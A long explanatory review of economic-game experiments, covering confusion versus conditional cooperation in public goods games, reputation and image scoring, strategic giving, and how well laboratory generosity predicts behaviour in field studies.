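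Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, used the strategy method with computer partners. Players fell into the same types as they do when playing with people, including conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the computers contributed more. Players who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more, and the usual control questions did not ensure that people understood the game. The types may therefore reflect different levels of understanding instead of different preferences.

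The first two studies of this kind had only 40 and 72 participants, who filled in the table for computer partners but not for people. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people fill in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that chose at random.

| | With people | With computers |
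|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |

Participants contributed 89% as much when playing with computers as when playing with people. 65% of participants were conditional cooperators with both, 9% were free riders with both, and only 7% cooperated conditionally with people but contributed nothing when playing with computers. The researchers consider only this last group to be genuine conditional cooperators.

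The form may have encouraged some of these contributions, since being asked for 21 answers in a table suggests that the answers should differ. In one version, the researchers filled in every box with the maximum contribution, and participants could change the numbers for free. Only one of 64 participants changed them all to zero when playing with computers.

The three experiments seem to disagree about how much confusion matters, but timing explains part of the difference. The table shows the share of contributions attributed to misunderstanding in each experiment, counted in people for Andreoni's and in tokens for the others.

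| Study | First decision | Last round | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | 81% | 14% | 33%, or up to 57% with the uncertain part |
| Houser and Kurzban | 74% | 27% | 54% |
| Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin | 89% | (one decision only) | 89% |

All three suggest that most first contributions have little to do with the other players. This is a serious problem for experiments in which people play only once, which researchers often prefer because they rule out strategic reasons to contribute.

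### Do players learn from their earnings?

If confused players contribute less as they learn, they should learn fastest when they can see their earnings. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) tested this in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* with 616 participants in Lausanne, most of them students. Groups of four stayed together for nine rounds, with a return of 0.4, and the experimenters varied only the feedback after each round.

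| Feedback | Groups | Fall in contributions per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 points |
| What the partners contributed | 53 | 1.9 points |
| One's own earnings | 40 | 3.6 points |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 points |

Showing players their earnings as well as their partners' contributions made contributions fall significantly faster, even though a player who understands the game can work out the earnings from the contributions. Information about partners, which matters most to conditional cooperators, did not significantly speed up the decline compared with no feedback. However, the estimate is imprecise, and such information could have added as much as 2.2 points per round to the decline, which is close to the average decline in published games.

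Participants also made one decision with computer partners before the game and another after it. Before the game, 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%, not far below the 47% they gave to people in the first round. After the game, contributions to computers had fallen most among those who had seen their earnings, as one would expect if they had learned how the payoffs work.

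At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should consider what the others contribute. Only 25% correctly answered no, while 72% answered yes or sometimes. Of the 153 people who answered correctly, 69% had still contributed to computers before the game, and 49% did so afterwards. So some people give money to a computer for reasons this question does not detect.

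The researchers also asked participants about their motives. Most (54%) said they wanted to make as much money as possible, and another 6% wanted to make more than others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin take this as evidence against widespread altruism. However, 28% said they wanted to avoid unequal outcomes and 12% wanted the group to do well, so 40% reported a social motive.

Players can learn to contribute less even if they don't know that they are in a game with others. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, participants put virtual coins into a "black box" and saw what came back. With three players and a return of 0.4 per coin, they put in an average of 3.0 out of 20 coins in the last of 16 rounds when their hidden partners were people and 4.7 when they were computers. The difference was not significant. With a return of 0.8, they still put in around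 half. A player then loses only 0.2 of each coin put in, instead of 0.6, and changes in what the partners put in easily hide such a small loss. Learning could therefore explain why contributions stay higher when the return is higher, without any appeal to kindness.

Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012), who also limited players' information, came to a different conclusion in *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game*. They found that simple learning could not produce the changes in contributions that economists usually attribute to conditional cooperators, and concluded that confusion and learning do not fully explain cooperation or its decline.

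### Replies to the confusion argument

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, ran two experiments in which they trained participants more thoroughly. Participants had to answer ten questions about the game correctly before they could continue. Afterwards, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in the other failed a question about how to maximize their own payoff. Participants contributed significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types also differed. The researchers concluded that social preferences play a crucial role when people play with each other, and suggested that those who still contributed when playing with computers were mainly following social norms.

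Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that the result depends on which question researchers ask. Wang, Li and colleagues asked how much a player should contribute to earn the most if the others had contributed 30 units. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had earlier asked whether the best contribution depends on what others contribute. Anyone who understands the game should answer "zero" to the first question and "no" to the other. But 74% of the participants in the second experiment got Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West's question wrong, even after their training.

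Strømland and colleagues suggest that some players wrongly believe that their choice can influence the others within the same round. They also cite an experiment by Fosgaard and co-authors in which about 40% of the 2,042 participants failed a question like Wang's despite having passed a quiz. In that experiment, the mix of types depended substantially on who was confused.

In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that Wang, Li and colleagues could not show that the training had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Trained players also continued to contribute substantial amounts to computers. In *Reply to Strømland et al* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström*, Wang and his co-authors answer both criticisms by arguing that experimenters should minimize confusion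 and not use it to explain cooperation.

That is good advice for new experiments, but it doesn't show what the older ones measured. If people need ten questions with corrections to understand the game, earlier players who had fewer questions probably understood it less well. Trained players may contribute out of kindness even if much of the published evidence on untrained players reflects confusion.

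Most confused players don't know that they are confused, so asking players whether they understood is not enough. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results. In Burton-Chellew and Guérin's experiment, 3% said they did not know the answer to the comprehension question, but 72% answered it incorrectly.

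### Do people treat computers like people?

People might contribute to computers because they apply social habits to machines. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, against a person, a computer or a roulette wheel. They cooperated about as much with the computer as with the person, but chose the selfish option 16% more often with the roulette wheel. A computer may therefore be a poor stand-in for a partner without feelings. However, these participants knew nothing about how the computer made its choices, whereas players in the public goods experiments knew that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance or random.

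Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin argue that the usual interpretation would be doubtful even if people cooperated with computers out of habit. People may also cooperate automatically with strangers whom they will never meet again, and their contributions would then be weak evidence of how they value the strangers' payoffs. This is a fair objection to using contributions to measure inequality aversion. It matters less to researchers who want to measure how strongly people follow a norm of doing one's part, because such a habit may also guide people outside the laboratory.

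### Recent work

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) describes a repeated game in 134 Honduran villages. The experimenters invited 40 adults in each village, and 15 to 20 took part in each session. They played in groups of five. The experimenters doubled each group's pot and shared it equally, which gives the usual return of 0.4 to each player for every unit contributed. The groups settled into lasting low or high contributions.

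The divergence between groups is hard to explain if players learn only from their own earnings, because contributing a token costs the player 0.6 in every group, so contributions should drift down in all of them. Conditional cooperation explains it more easily, since small differences at the start can grow when people respond to each other. But players who wrongly believe that their best choice depends on what others do would also follow their group. Some villagers may also have had a selfish reason to cooperate, because they would meet again after the session.

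*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (2026) uses a machine learning technique that infers the goals that would explain a series of choices. Any such technique has to assume something about what players understand, because a player who wants to help the group and one who thinks contributing will earn them more money can make exactly the same choices.

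### What each side still has to show

People might contribute to computers out of habit or because of norms, so these contributions are not enough to establish confusion. To show that confusion explains contributions, researchers would need to correct players' mistaken beliefs and find that they then contribute less to people than a group given ordinary instructions. They should also check that the result does not depend on the table of 21 answers or on players treating the computer as human. A roulette wheel may be a better control than a computer.

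Researchers who attribute contributions to kindness need the same comparison group, and they must show that players who understand the game still contribute to people. Fosgaard and Wengström recommend paying participants to answer several questions about which choice earns a player the most and which is best for the group. A player may know that contributing nothing maximizes his or her own earnings without realizing that contributing helps the others.

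In the experiment with 845 participants, 140 people passed a strict test of whether they knew how to maximize their income, by contributing nothing to computers in any row of the table. Of these, 73 (52%) also contributed nothing to people, but 61 (44%) were conditional cooperators with people. Conditional cooperators were therefore almost as common in this group as in the 2001 experiment. The researchers' figure of 7% is these 61 people as a share of all participants. People who pass such a test may also differ in other ways from those who fail it, so the 44% may not apply to everyone else.

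## Games in which later partners learn how a player behaved

Even players who fully understand the payoffs can have a selfish reason to contribute if the people who later decide whether to help them know what they did. This fits Bradley and colleagues' pooled figures, in which observation had about twice as large an effect when others could respond later. To study these reputation effects, experimenters show a record of each player's choices to someone who can then help or refuse that player. Players usually act under invented names, so others can connect them to their record during the session but not outside it.

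### When a good record pays

Suppose helping someone costs c and being helped later is worth b. A selfish player gains by helping if this raises the chance of being helped later by more than c/b. With c = 1 and b = 4, the chance must rise by more than 25 percentage points. A rise from 40% to 70% is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, which exceeds the cost of 1, but a rise from 40% to 60% is worth only 0.8. If several later partners see the same record, these gains add up. With five later partners, the player gains if each becomes just over 5 percentage points more likely to help.

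Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund modeled this idea in computer simulations in 1998. Each simulated player had an image score, which rose by one point when the player helped somebody and fell by one when the player refused. Players who helped only those with high enough scores could take over the population. Researchers call it indirect reciprocity when third parties help people because those people have helped others.

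The theory's weakness is that players who refuse to help somebody with a bad record also lower their own score. A selfish player should therefore ignore the recipient's score and help just often enough to keep their own respectable. In 2001, Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein showed that such players could invade Nowak and Sigmund's population. If everybody played this way, nobody would reward good records, so players would have no reason to build one. Experimenters therefore need to establish separately whether people reward those who helped others and whether people help in order to earn such rewards.

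### Helping those who helped others

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, tested the simulation as a game with 79 people. In each round, some players saw how often an anonymous partner had given before, then chose whether to give that partner money or keep it. Players knew that they would never meet the same person with the roles reversed, so nobody could return a favour or take revenge.

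Players who received money had higher image scores than players who did not. The researchers measured each score as a deviation from the group's average in that round. Raw scores tend to rise as a game goes on, so a score of 2 may be high in an early round but average in a late one.

*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020), a replication at Middlesex University, lists nine earlier follow-ups, all of which supported the original result. Five came from the original researchers, and none of the nine repeated the original analysis. The replication repeated it with six groups of ten players. Recipients who got money had image scores 0.92 points above their group's average, while those who were refused scored 0.46 points below it (p = 0.015).

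The analysis leaves out the 11 players who always gave or never gave, since they could not have been choosing between recipients. The result was also significant in a different statistical model, but only with the same exclusions. The evidence is therefore about people who sometimes give and sometimes refuse, and it probably overstates how much reputation matters to the average player. The replication also found no significant relationship between players' final image scores and their final earnings (r = −0.14), so donors may reward players with good records, but not enough to repay what those players gave.

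### Alternating a public good with a helping game

If people withhold help from those with bad records, the threat of losing help might also keep people contributing to a public good. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002), in *Reputation helps solve the 'tragedy of the commons'*, tested this with 114 first-year students in groups of six. In a public goods round, each player could put either DM 2.50 or nothing into a pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each contributor got back about DM 0.83 of their own DM 2.50, a loss of DM 1.67. In a helping round, each player could give DM 2.50 to one particular player, who would receive DM 4. Before each helping decision, a shared screen showed what the potential recipient had done in both kinds of round.

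Ten groups alternated between the public goods game and the helping game for 16 rounds. The other nine groups played eight public goods rounds followed by eight helping rounds. Contributions fell steeply in these nine groups, as they usually do, but did not fall significantly in the alternating groups, where they were much higher on average. The alternating groups also earned significantly more from the public good.

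Players who had refused to contribute were more likely to be refused help in the next helping round. Punishing free riders this way costs the punisher no money, unlike paying to fine them, because a player who refuses to help keeps the DM 2.50. The main drawback is that refusing harms the player's own record.

A selfish player gains money from a contribution that costs DM 1.67 if it raises the chances of receiving DM 4 in later helping rounds by more than 42 percentage points in total. If no helping rounds remain, the contribution can only lose money. All 19 groups finished with four more public goods rounds, and the experimenters told about half of the groups that no helping rounds would follow. Contributions fell in these groups but not in the others. This happened whether the groups had alternated between the two kinds of round or played them in blocks, so the prospect of another helping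 round was enough to sustain contributions.

In a related experiment, the same researchers measured how much players benefited from a good record. Players in groups of seven could give DM 2.50 to another player and then DM 2.50 to the children's charity UNICEF, and everyone saw both decisions. One student in each group was secretly following instructions. This student always gave to UNICEF in six groups and never did in the other six. In all twelve groups, the student gave to other players every second time.

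Potential donors refused the student 30% of the time in the first set of groups and 52% in the second. A rise of 22 percentage points in the chance of receiving DM 4 is worth 88 pfennigs, far less than the DM 2.50 it cost. The researchers put the return at 33 pfennigs for each mark given. The students who always gave also won more votes, 8 to 3 in total, when the experimenters unexpectedly asked everyone to elect a delegate to the students' council. Observers noticed and rewarded generosity to outsiders, but a player who wanted only money would have done better not to give.

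Donors might refuse to help free riders as direct retaliation for their own losses. A later experiment by the same researchers, with 228 students, tested this by reshuffling players between the games. Three of a free rider's five potential helpers came from a different public goods group and had lost nothing to that player. These outsiders refused free riders about as often as the free rider's own group members did. However, 45% of the students said they had not kept track of whom they had played with in which game, so many of them may have responded only to the record on the screen.

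### One name that counts and one that does not

Contributions might also have held up in the alternating groups because switching between two games confused people or overloaded their attention. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004), in *Strategic investment in reputation*, ruled this out by giving each of 120 students two invented names. Only the choices a player made under one of these names appeared on the screen when somebody later decided whether to help that player. After ten practice rounds, the groups of six played 15 public goods rounds without knowing whether more helping rounds would follow.

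| Order of the names | Contributed under the tracked name | Contributed under the untracked name |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked for ten rounds, then untracked for five | 63.0% | 43.7% |
| Untracked for ten rounds, then tracked for five | 66.0% | 48.2% |

The same people contributed 18 to 19 percentage points more often when the choice could affect their chances of getting help. They adjusted in both directions, so a general decline in contributions over time cannot explain the difference. Players also earned more per round under the tracked name because the group contributed more.

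The 44 to 48% who contributed under the untracked name did not all do so out of kindness. Group members still saw each other's contributions under that name and could respond in the next public goods round, so a selfish player might contribute to keep the others contributing. Some players may also have misunderstood the payoffs, as in other public goods games. The design gives a good estimate of how much the helping game added to contributions, but does not show why players contributed under the untracked name.

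### Public and private records

A donor who rewards a good record in the games above usually improves their own record too. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated rewarding others from improving one's own record by making only half of the players' records public at any time. They ran five sessions in Zurich, each with 16 students and 80 periods. In each period, the computer paired the players at random and made one of them the donor. Helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15. A player's score was the number of times they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Each player's score was public for 40 periods and private for the other 40, and all players knew this from the start.

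The table shows how often donors helped recipients who had already made five decisions.

| | Recipient's score is public | Recipient's score is private |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's score is public | 74% | 69% |
| Donor's score is private | 37% | 32% |

Donors helped about twice as often when their own choices went on a public record. This 37-point difference is the effect of strategy. In all five sessions, donors with private scores helped high-scoring recipients more often than low-scoring ones, although they had nothing to gain. Engelmann and Fischbacher call this pure indirect reciprocity and consider their result the first clear laboratory evidence for it. The 32% in the last cell needs another explanation, because those donors had no reputation to protect and no record to reward. Some of it may be kindness. Engelmann and Fischbacher also point out that the experimenters could still see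 private choices, which may have mattered to some players.

The selfish calculation explains the pattern of scores quite well. Each decision stays on a player's record for five turns as donor. Players are recipients about as often as donors, so about five potential helpers see each decision. Helping is therefore profitable if it makes each of them more than 6 / (5 × 15), or 8 percentage points, more likely to help. Engelmann and Fischbacher's figures for the profit from each score imply the following chances of getting help.

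| Recipient's public score | Chance of getting help | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 points |
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 points |
| 2 | 30% | 1.03 points |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 points |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 points |
| 5 | 66% | 1.92 points |

Raising a public score from 3 to 4 increases the chance of being helped by about 22 percentage points, well over the required 8, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 1 or 2. A selfish player should therefore help four times out of five, and 4 was the most common public score. Donors with public scores helped more when their score was below 4 and less when it was above 4. The most common private score was 0, at about 40% of the total.

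Engelmann and Fischbacher (2004), in an earlier version of the paper, classified each of the 80 players. Twenty never helped when their score was private but helped several times when it was public. Another 23 helped at least twice as often with a public score as with a private one. Only 16 were not strategic at all, including four who always helped and one who never did. About half of the players clearly favoured recipients with good records, including 8 of the 20 who helped only in public.

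The remaining 12 of those 20 played as Leimar and Hammerstein had predicted, looking after their own score and ignoring everybody else's. Players who were strongly strategic and did not reward good records earned 1.23 times their session's average, while players who rewarded good records and were at most weakly strategic earned 0.69 times the average. If people copied whoever earned most, the players who made a good reputation worth having would gradually disappear. Giving donors more information could prevent this, by letting them tell a player who refused a free rider from one who refused somebody helpful. Engelmann and Fischbacher's donors saw only how often a recipient had helped, not whom.

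The results are also hard to explain by inequality aversion. Up to a score of 4, players with better records were richer on average. A donor who wanted to reduce inequality would have favoured recipients with poor records, but donors did the opposite. The researchers think a model by David Levine (1998) fits better, in which people care more about others whom they believe to be altruistic.

### Competing to be chosen

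In all of these games, the computer decides who meets whom. Outside the laboratory, people often choose their business partners and friends, and *Reputation based cooperation* lists partner choice among the ways help can go to those who cooperate. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer studied partner choice in *Partner choice creates competitive altruism in humans* (2007). Participants played a cooperative game for money, with or without an audience. In one condition, an observer could then choose one of the players as a partner.

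Participants were most generous when they could be chosen, and observers tended to choose the most generous players. Players compete to be generous because being chosen depends only on how their giving ranks against that of others. Suppose being chosen is worth $4 and a rival gives $5. A player who also gives $5 has an even chance of being picked. Giving $6 makes being picked certain, which is worth an extra $2 on average and costs only $1 more. But the rival can reason in the same way, so both may give far more than they would in private.

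Barclay and Willer also found that people were more sceptical of generosity when a player had more to gain by faking it. Large gifts in such a game are therefore hard to interpret, because neither the researcher nor the other players can tell how much of a gift is meant to attract later partners.

### Self-image, social image and reputation compared

People also give to look good to observers who can't do anything for them, and some give to look good to themselves. Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt compared all three motives in a laboratory experiment with 423 participants in groups of three. Player A, the dictator, and a charity each started with 100 units. A could give to the charity or take from it, and the experimenters doubled any gift. Player B controlled a separate cash box of 100 units and could send A any part of it, which the experimenters also doubled. Player C only watched.

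| Who saw A's choice | What could motivate A | Change in the charity's account |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Self-image and altruism | +10.6% |
| C, who could not respond | The same, plus social image | +2.1% |
| B, who could reward A | The same, plus reputation | Significantly higher than in both other versions |

The first two results do not differ significantly (p = 0.61). When B was watching, more people gave and fewer took, and A tended to give more when expecting a larger reward.

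This comparison probably exaggerates how strongly reputation works elsewhere, because B could reward A for free. B's pay was fixed at 100 units, and whatever stayed in the cash box went back to the experimenters. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's game, donors had to pay 6 points to reward somebody. Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt describe the reward version as arguably an upper bound on what self-image and social image could achieve. Subtracting one version from the other also assumes that the motives add up. A person who would have given out of kindness may enjoy giving less when a reward is on offer, and the difference between the versions would then understate the effect of the reward itself.

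### Trust game transfers minus dictator gifts

Researchers can also measure strategic giving by having the same person play a trust game and a dictator game. In a trust game, a sender gives some money to another player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the gift, often by three, and the trustee may send back any part of the result. If gifts triple, a selfish sender profits whenever the trustee returns more than a third of what arrives. Dictators have no such reason to give, so the amount sent in the trust game minus the dictator gift should show how much of the transfer was an investment. The economist James Cox set out this kind of comparison in 2004.

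Keupp, Grüneisen and colleagues (2026), in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*, used the measure with 297 people in Britain. Most gave the same amount in both games, so their difference was zero. A zero may mean that the transfer in the trust game was not an investment, but people who follow a simple rule, such as giving half, also score zero, as do people who give everything in both games and cannot give more.

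The payments may have mattered too. Participants knew that some games were real and others hypothetical, but not which. The trustee was in fact a computer program. People who doubted that a real trustee would reply had little reason to invest.

The same participants also played a computer game in which they could help another player at some risk to themselves. In some trials the other player could return the favour later, and in others that was clearly impossible. In this game, most people did help more when the other player could reciprocate. Scores on the two measures of strategic cooperation and on a third game showed only low to moderate correlations with each other. A finding that one group gives more strategically than another may therefore not hold with a different pair of games.

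The subtraction also requires the experimenter to multiply gifts by the same amount in both games. If gifts are tripled only in the trust game, a generous person may send more there without expecting anything back, because each dollar sent gives the recipient three. Senders in a trust game may also hold back for fear of being cheated, which lowers the difference between the games and can hide a wish to invest.

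### Responding to the recipient's past

Some experimenters show dictators what the recipient did earlier while keeping the dictator's own choice private. The dictator cannot earn a reputation, so any reward for past generosity is sincere. In a similar 1986 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, students gave up a dollar to share with a classmate who had been fair to somebody else. But a dictator who learns that the recipient gave $4 learns both that the recipient deserves a reward and that $4 may be a normal gift, and also sees the recipient as a particular person instead of a stranger.

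Servátka (2007), in *Separating Reputation, Social Influence, and Identification Effects in a Dictator Game*, tried to measure these three effects separately. Students at the University of Arizona had $10 each and could send any part of it, and the experimenter tripled whatever they sent. The procedure was double-blind. The early dictators did not know beforehand that later players might see their gifts, so they could not have been giving to build a reputation.

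| What the dictator learned | Possible effects | Dictators | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own earlier gift | Reputation, social influence, identification | 34 | $3.03 |
| Another dictator's earlier gift | Social influence, identification | 34 | $2.71 |
| The day of the month on which the recipient was born | Identification | 35 | $2.03 |
| Nothing | None | 34 | $1.70 |

Learning a birthday barely raised gifts, and learning what somebody else had given did not raise them significantly either. Learning the recipient's own gift raised them significantly compared with learning nothing or a birthday. The most important comparison is between the top two rows, where the evidence for a difference is weak. The averages do not differ significantly (p = 0.32), and one-sided tests based on ranks and medians give p-values between 0.04 and 0.08.

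The pattern is clearer when the averages are split by whether the earlier gift was zero. Dictators gave $2.14 on average to recipients who had given nothing and $3.26 to recipients who had given something. Dictators who saw a stranger's gift instead gave more after seeing a zero, averaging $5.00 compared with $2.11 after a positive gift. Only seven dictators in each group saw a zero, and three of the seven in the second group gave away all $10. Servátka offers no explanation for these three gifts, which made up nearly a third of all the money that group gave. Without them, the group's average gift would have been $2.00, about the same as among dictators who saw a birthday.

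The baseline is also an imperfect control because its dictators decided at the start of the session, while those in the other three rows had already been recipients in an earlier task. The birthday group is a fairer comparison because its dictators had also been recipients. Gifts were still higher than in that group when the dictator knew the recipient's record (one-sided p = 0.03).

### A public good among neighbours

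Neighbours can remember a person's behaviour for years, while laboratory records last only an hour or so. Erez Yoeli, Moshe Hoffman, David Rand and Martin Nowak made use of this longer memory in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment* (2013). They worked with a Californian electricity company that wanted customers to accept a device on their air conditioners, which the company could use to reduce demand and prevent blackouts. Households that joined gave up a little comfort, and everyone benefited from the more reliable supply, including those who did not join.

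The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of housing developments. On some sheets, residents wrote their name and unit number, so neighbours could see who had joined. On others, they wrote only a code. Among the 2,413 people in the study, about three times as many signed up when their names were visible. The effect was more than four times that of a $25 payment the company had previously offered.

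Yoeli and co-authors found further signs that residents cared about their reputation. The effect was larger in apartment buildings, where neighbours meet more often, and among owners, who tend to stay longer than tenants. People who will live near the same neighbours for years have more to gain from their good opinion. But the experiment can't separate the motives that Bolton, Dimant and Schmidt compared. Residents may have hoped for favours, feared awkward conversations, or wanted their neighbours to think well of them. Names may also have persuaded residents by showing that friends had joined, which codes could not do.

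The effect of a player's record also depends on how observers interpret it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Warmth Centrality in Social Cognitive Networks of Fairness Reputation Across Players*, showed 122 Chinese students ten decisions by each of several players and asked for their impressions. The students rated fair dictators as warmer and more trustworthy than unfair ones. They also rated fair proposers in the ultimatum game above unfair ones, but by a smaller margin, which fits the idea that a fair offer improves a proposer's reputation less when the proposer may have made it only for fear of refusal.

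The students rated responders who turned down unfair offers as fairer, more trustworthy and more competent than responders who accepted them, but also as less warm, less altruistic and less cooperative. The students only gave ratings, so the study does not show whom they would have paid. Still, a single image score could not represent this mixed reputation, and a later partner might help or avoid the same player depending on whether the next task required firmness or generosity.

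## Whether choices in these games predict anything else

Researchers who call a dictator generous for giving away $3 in a laboratory usually expect the same person to be generous in other games, on other days and in ordinary life. To test this, they have to follow the same people across decisions, but most experiments on these games compare different groups of people.

### The same people in four games

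Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested whether Fehr and Schmidt's inequality aversion formula could predict a person's choices in one game from their choices in another. At Royal Holloway, University of London, 72 non-economics students played an ultimatum game, a modified dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. They learned nothing about each other's choices until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen game.

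The researchers used two of the games to estimate each student's weights on being behind (α) and being ahead (β). In the ultimatum game, students stated which offers out of £20 they would accept. Someone who accepts £6 but refuses £5 should be indifferent at about £5.50. An offer of s is worth s − α × (20 − 2s) and refusing is worth 0, so this student's α is 5.5/9, or about 0.61. In the modified dictator game, students chose 21 times between keeping all £20 and giving both players the same amount, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Someone who keeps the £20 when the alternative is £10 each, but switches at £11 each, is indifferent at about £10.50, so 20 − 20β = 10.5 and β is about 0.48.

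The researchers excluded eleven students whose answers had no single switching point. Among the other 61, the weights on being behind (α) were distributed much as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, and the weights on being ahead (β) were somewhat higher than they had assumed. However, 23 of the 61 minded being ahead more than being behind, which Fehr and Schmidt had ruled out. The two weights were also unrelated (a correlation of −0.03), although Fehr and Schmidt had expected people with a high α to have a high β as well.

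The next step was to predict the other decisions from β. In the prisoner's dilemma, one student moved first and the other responded. Each got £14 if both cooperated and £10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that student got £7 and the other £17. A student whose partner has cooperated gets a utility of 14 from cooperating and 17 − 10β from defecting, so should cooperate if β is above 0.3. The threshold for contributing to the public good is also 0.3, because the return was 0.7, but students above it may still contribute nothing if they expect nothing from their partner. In the ultimatum game, a proposer with a β above 0.5 should offer half.

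| Decision | Students with β above the threshold | Students who made this choice | Share among those above the threshold | Share among those below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | 33 of 59 | 29 of 59 | 55% | 42% |
| Contribute something to the public good | 41 of 61 | 44 of 61 | 76% | 65% |
| Cooperate after the partner has cooperated | 41 of 61 | 23 of 61 | 46% | 20% |

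The first row leaves out two students who offered more than half. In the first two rows, the number of students above the threshold is close to the number who made the choice, so the formula predicts the totals well. But students below the threshold made the same choices almost as often, and neither difference is significant. In the third row, far fewer students cooperated than the formula predicts, but those with a high β were more than twice as likely to cooperate (p = 0.055).

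The students in Blanco and colleagues' study behaved somewhat consistently across games. Those who repaid cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also offered more in the ultimatum game (a correlation of 0.49) and contributed more to the public good (0.41). Nine students were cooperative in all four of the decisions compared, and eleven were cooperative in none. The researchers suggest that these choices depend on reciprocity, meaning a willingness to repay kindness and an expectation that others will do the same. The dictator game can't measure this because a dictator has nobody to repay. Students' choices as dictators had a correlation of only 0.13 with their public goods contributions.

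### How chance weakens a correlation

Correlations are also low if a person's choice varies from day to day. A dictator who gives $3 on Monday might give nothing on Friday because of tiredness, a recent expense or a different reading of the instructions. A measure's reliability is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between people. Researchers can estimate it by having the same people play the same game again some weeks later and correlating the two sets of choices. Blanco and colleagues ran each game once, in a single session, so they could not separate unstable choices from stable motives that differ between games.

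If the chance variation in two measures is unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

Suppose that generosity as a dictator and generosity to charities have a true correlation of 0.4, and that a single choice of either kind has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation between one choice of each kind will be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The average of four such choices has a reliability of 0.8, so a researcher who averaged four of each kind would observe a correlation of 0.32.

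Studies in which people faced nearly the same decision twice give some idea of how stable such choices are. In an experiment by Benz and Meier, students at the University of Zurich received about 12 Swiss francs in class and could donate to a fund for students in need. The university's enrolment office asks students to give the same amount to the same fund every semester. Franzen and Pointner (2013), in *The external validity of giving in the dictator game*, report correlations of 0.25 to 0.4 between the two decisions across Benz and Meier's experiments, one of which used a different fund in class. Franzen and Pointner suspect that the students guessed the purpose of the experiment and tried to be consistent, which would have raised the correlations.

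### Misdirected letters and casino chips

Franzen and Pointner wanted to observe a second decision that participants would not recognize as part of an experiment. At the University of Cologne, 276 students divided €10 with a stranger in a double-blind dictator game, and 179 of them left an address for future studies. Four to five weeks later, the researchers put a letter in the mailboxes of the 27 who lived alone, so that nobody else could open it. The envelope carried the student's family name and first initial, with a slightly wrong address. It contained a €10 note and a message from a grandmother congratulating her grandchild on good school grades. The message gave the grandchild's full first name, such as "Alexander", which was not the student's.

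Fourteen of the 27 students sent the letter back, all with the money. They had given €3.36 on average as dictators, compared with €1.62 for those who kept it (p = 0.09). The correlation is about 0.33, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.63. Franzen and Pointner found the same pattern in a second study, in which the letters contained 20 Swiss francs and arrived two years after the dictator game. People who share a windfall seem somewhat more likely to return a lost letter. But the letter belongs to somebody else, so a person could return it out of honesty without being generous.

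Stoop (2013), in *From the lab to the field*, compared groups of people instead of following individuals. In the Dutch city of Tilburg, 80 households found a transparent envelope in their mailbox with two €5 notes and a thank-you card for a university volunteer who lived at another address. The envelope had a postmark, so it looked like a delivery error. Another 240 people received a similar envelope and knew they were in an experiment: 80 students in a laboratory, 80 citizens in a laboratory and 80 citizens who opened the instructions at home. All of them had to post or deliver the envelope themselves for the volunteer to get the money.

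About half of the people in each group passed the money on, and the differences between groups were not significant. Groups of 80 are large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 22 percentage points. The gap between the laboratory groups and the households was about 7.5 points, and Stoop would have needed 577 people in each group to detect it. The experiment therefore rules out only a large effect of knowing that researchers are involved.

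In *Natural-field dictator game shows no altruistic giving*, Winking and Mizer (2013) gave casino chips to people at a bus stop, who could share them with another bystander. Hardly anyone who didn't know they were in an experiment shared the chips. People who knew about the experiment from the start shared much more often.

The two results are compatible if people follow different rules about money that has an owner and money that does not. Stoop's envelope named its intended recipient, and most people think they should return other people's property whether or not a researcher is watching. At the bus stop, the bystander had no more claim to the chips than anyone else, and strangers do not normally share a windfall with whoever is nearby. Dictators in a laboratory also receive money that the recipient has no special claim to, but the experimenter then asks them to divide it. On this reading,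 the bus stop is a better comparison with the dictator game than the envelope is, and the experimenter's request accounts for much of what dictators give.

### Seven games and five requests

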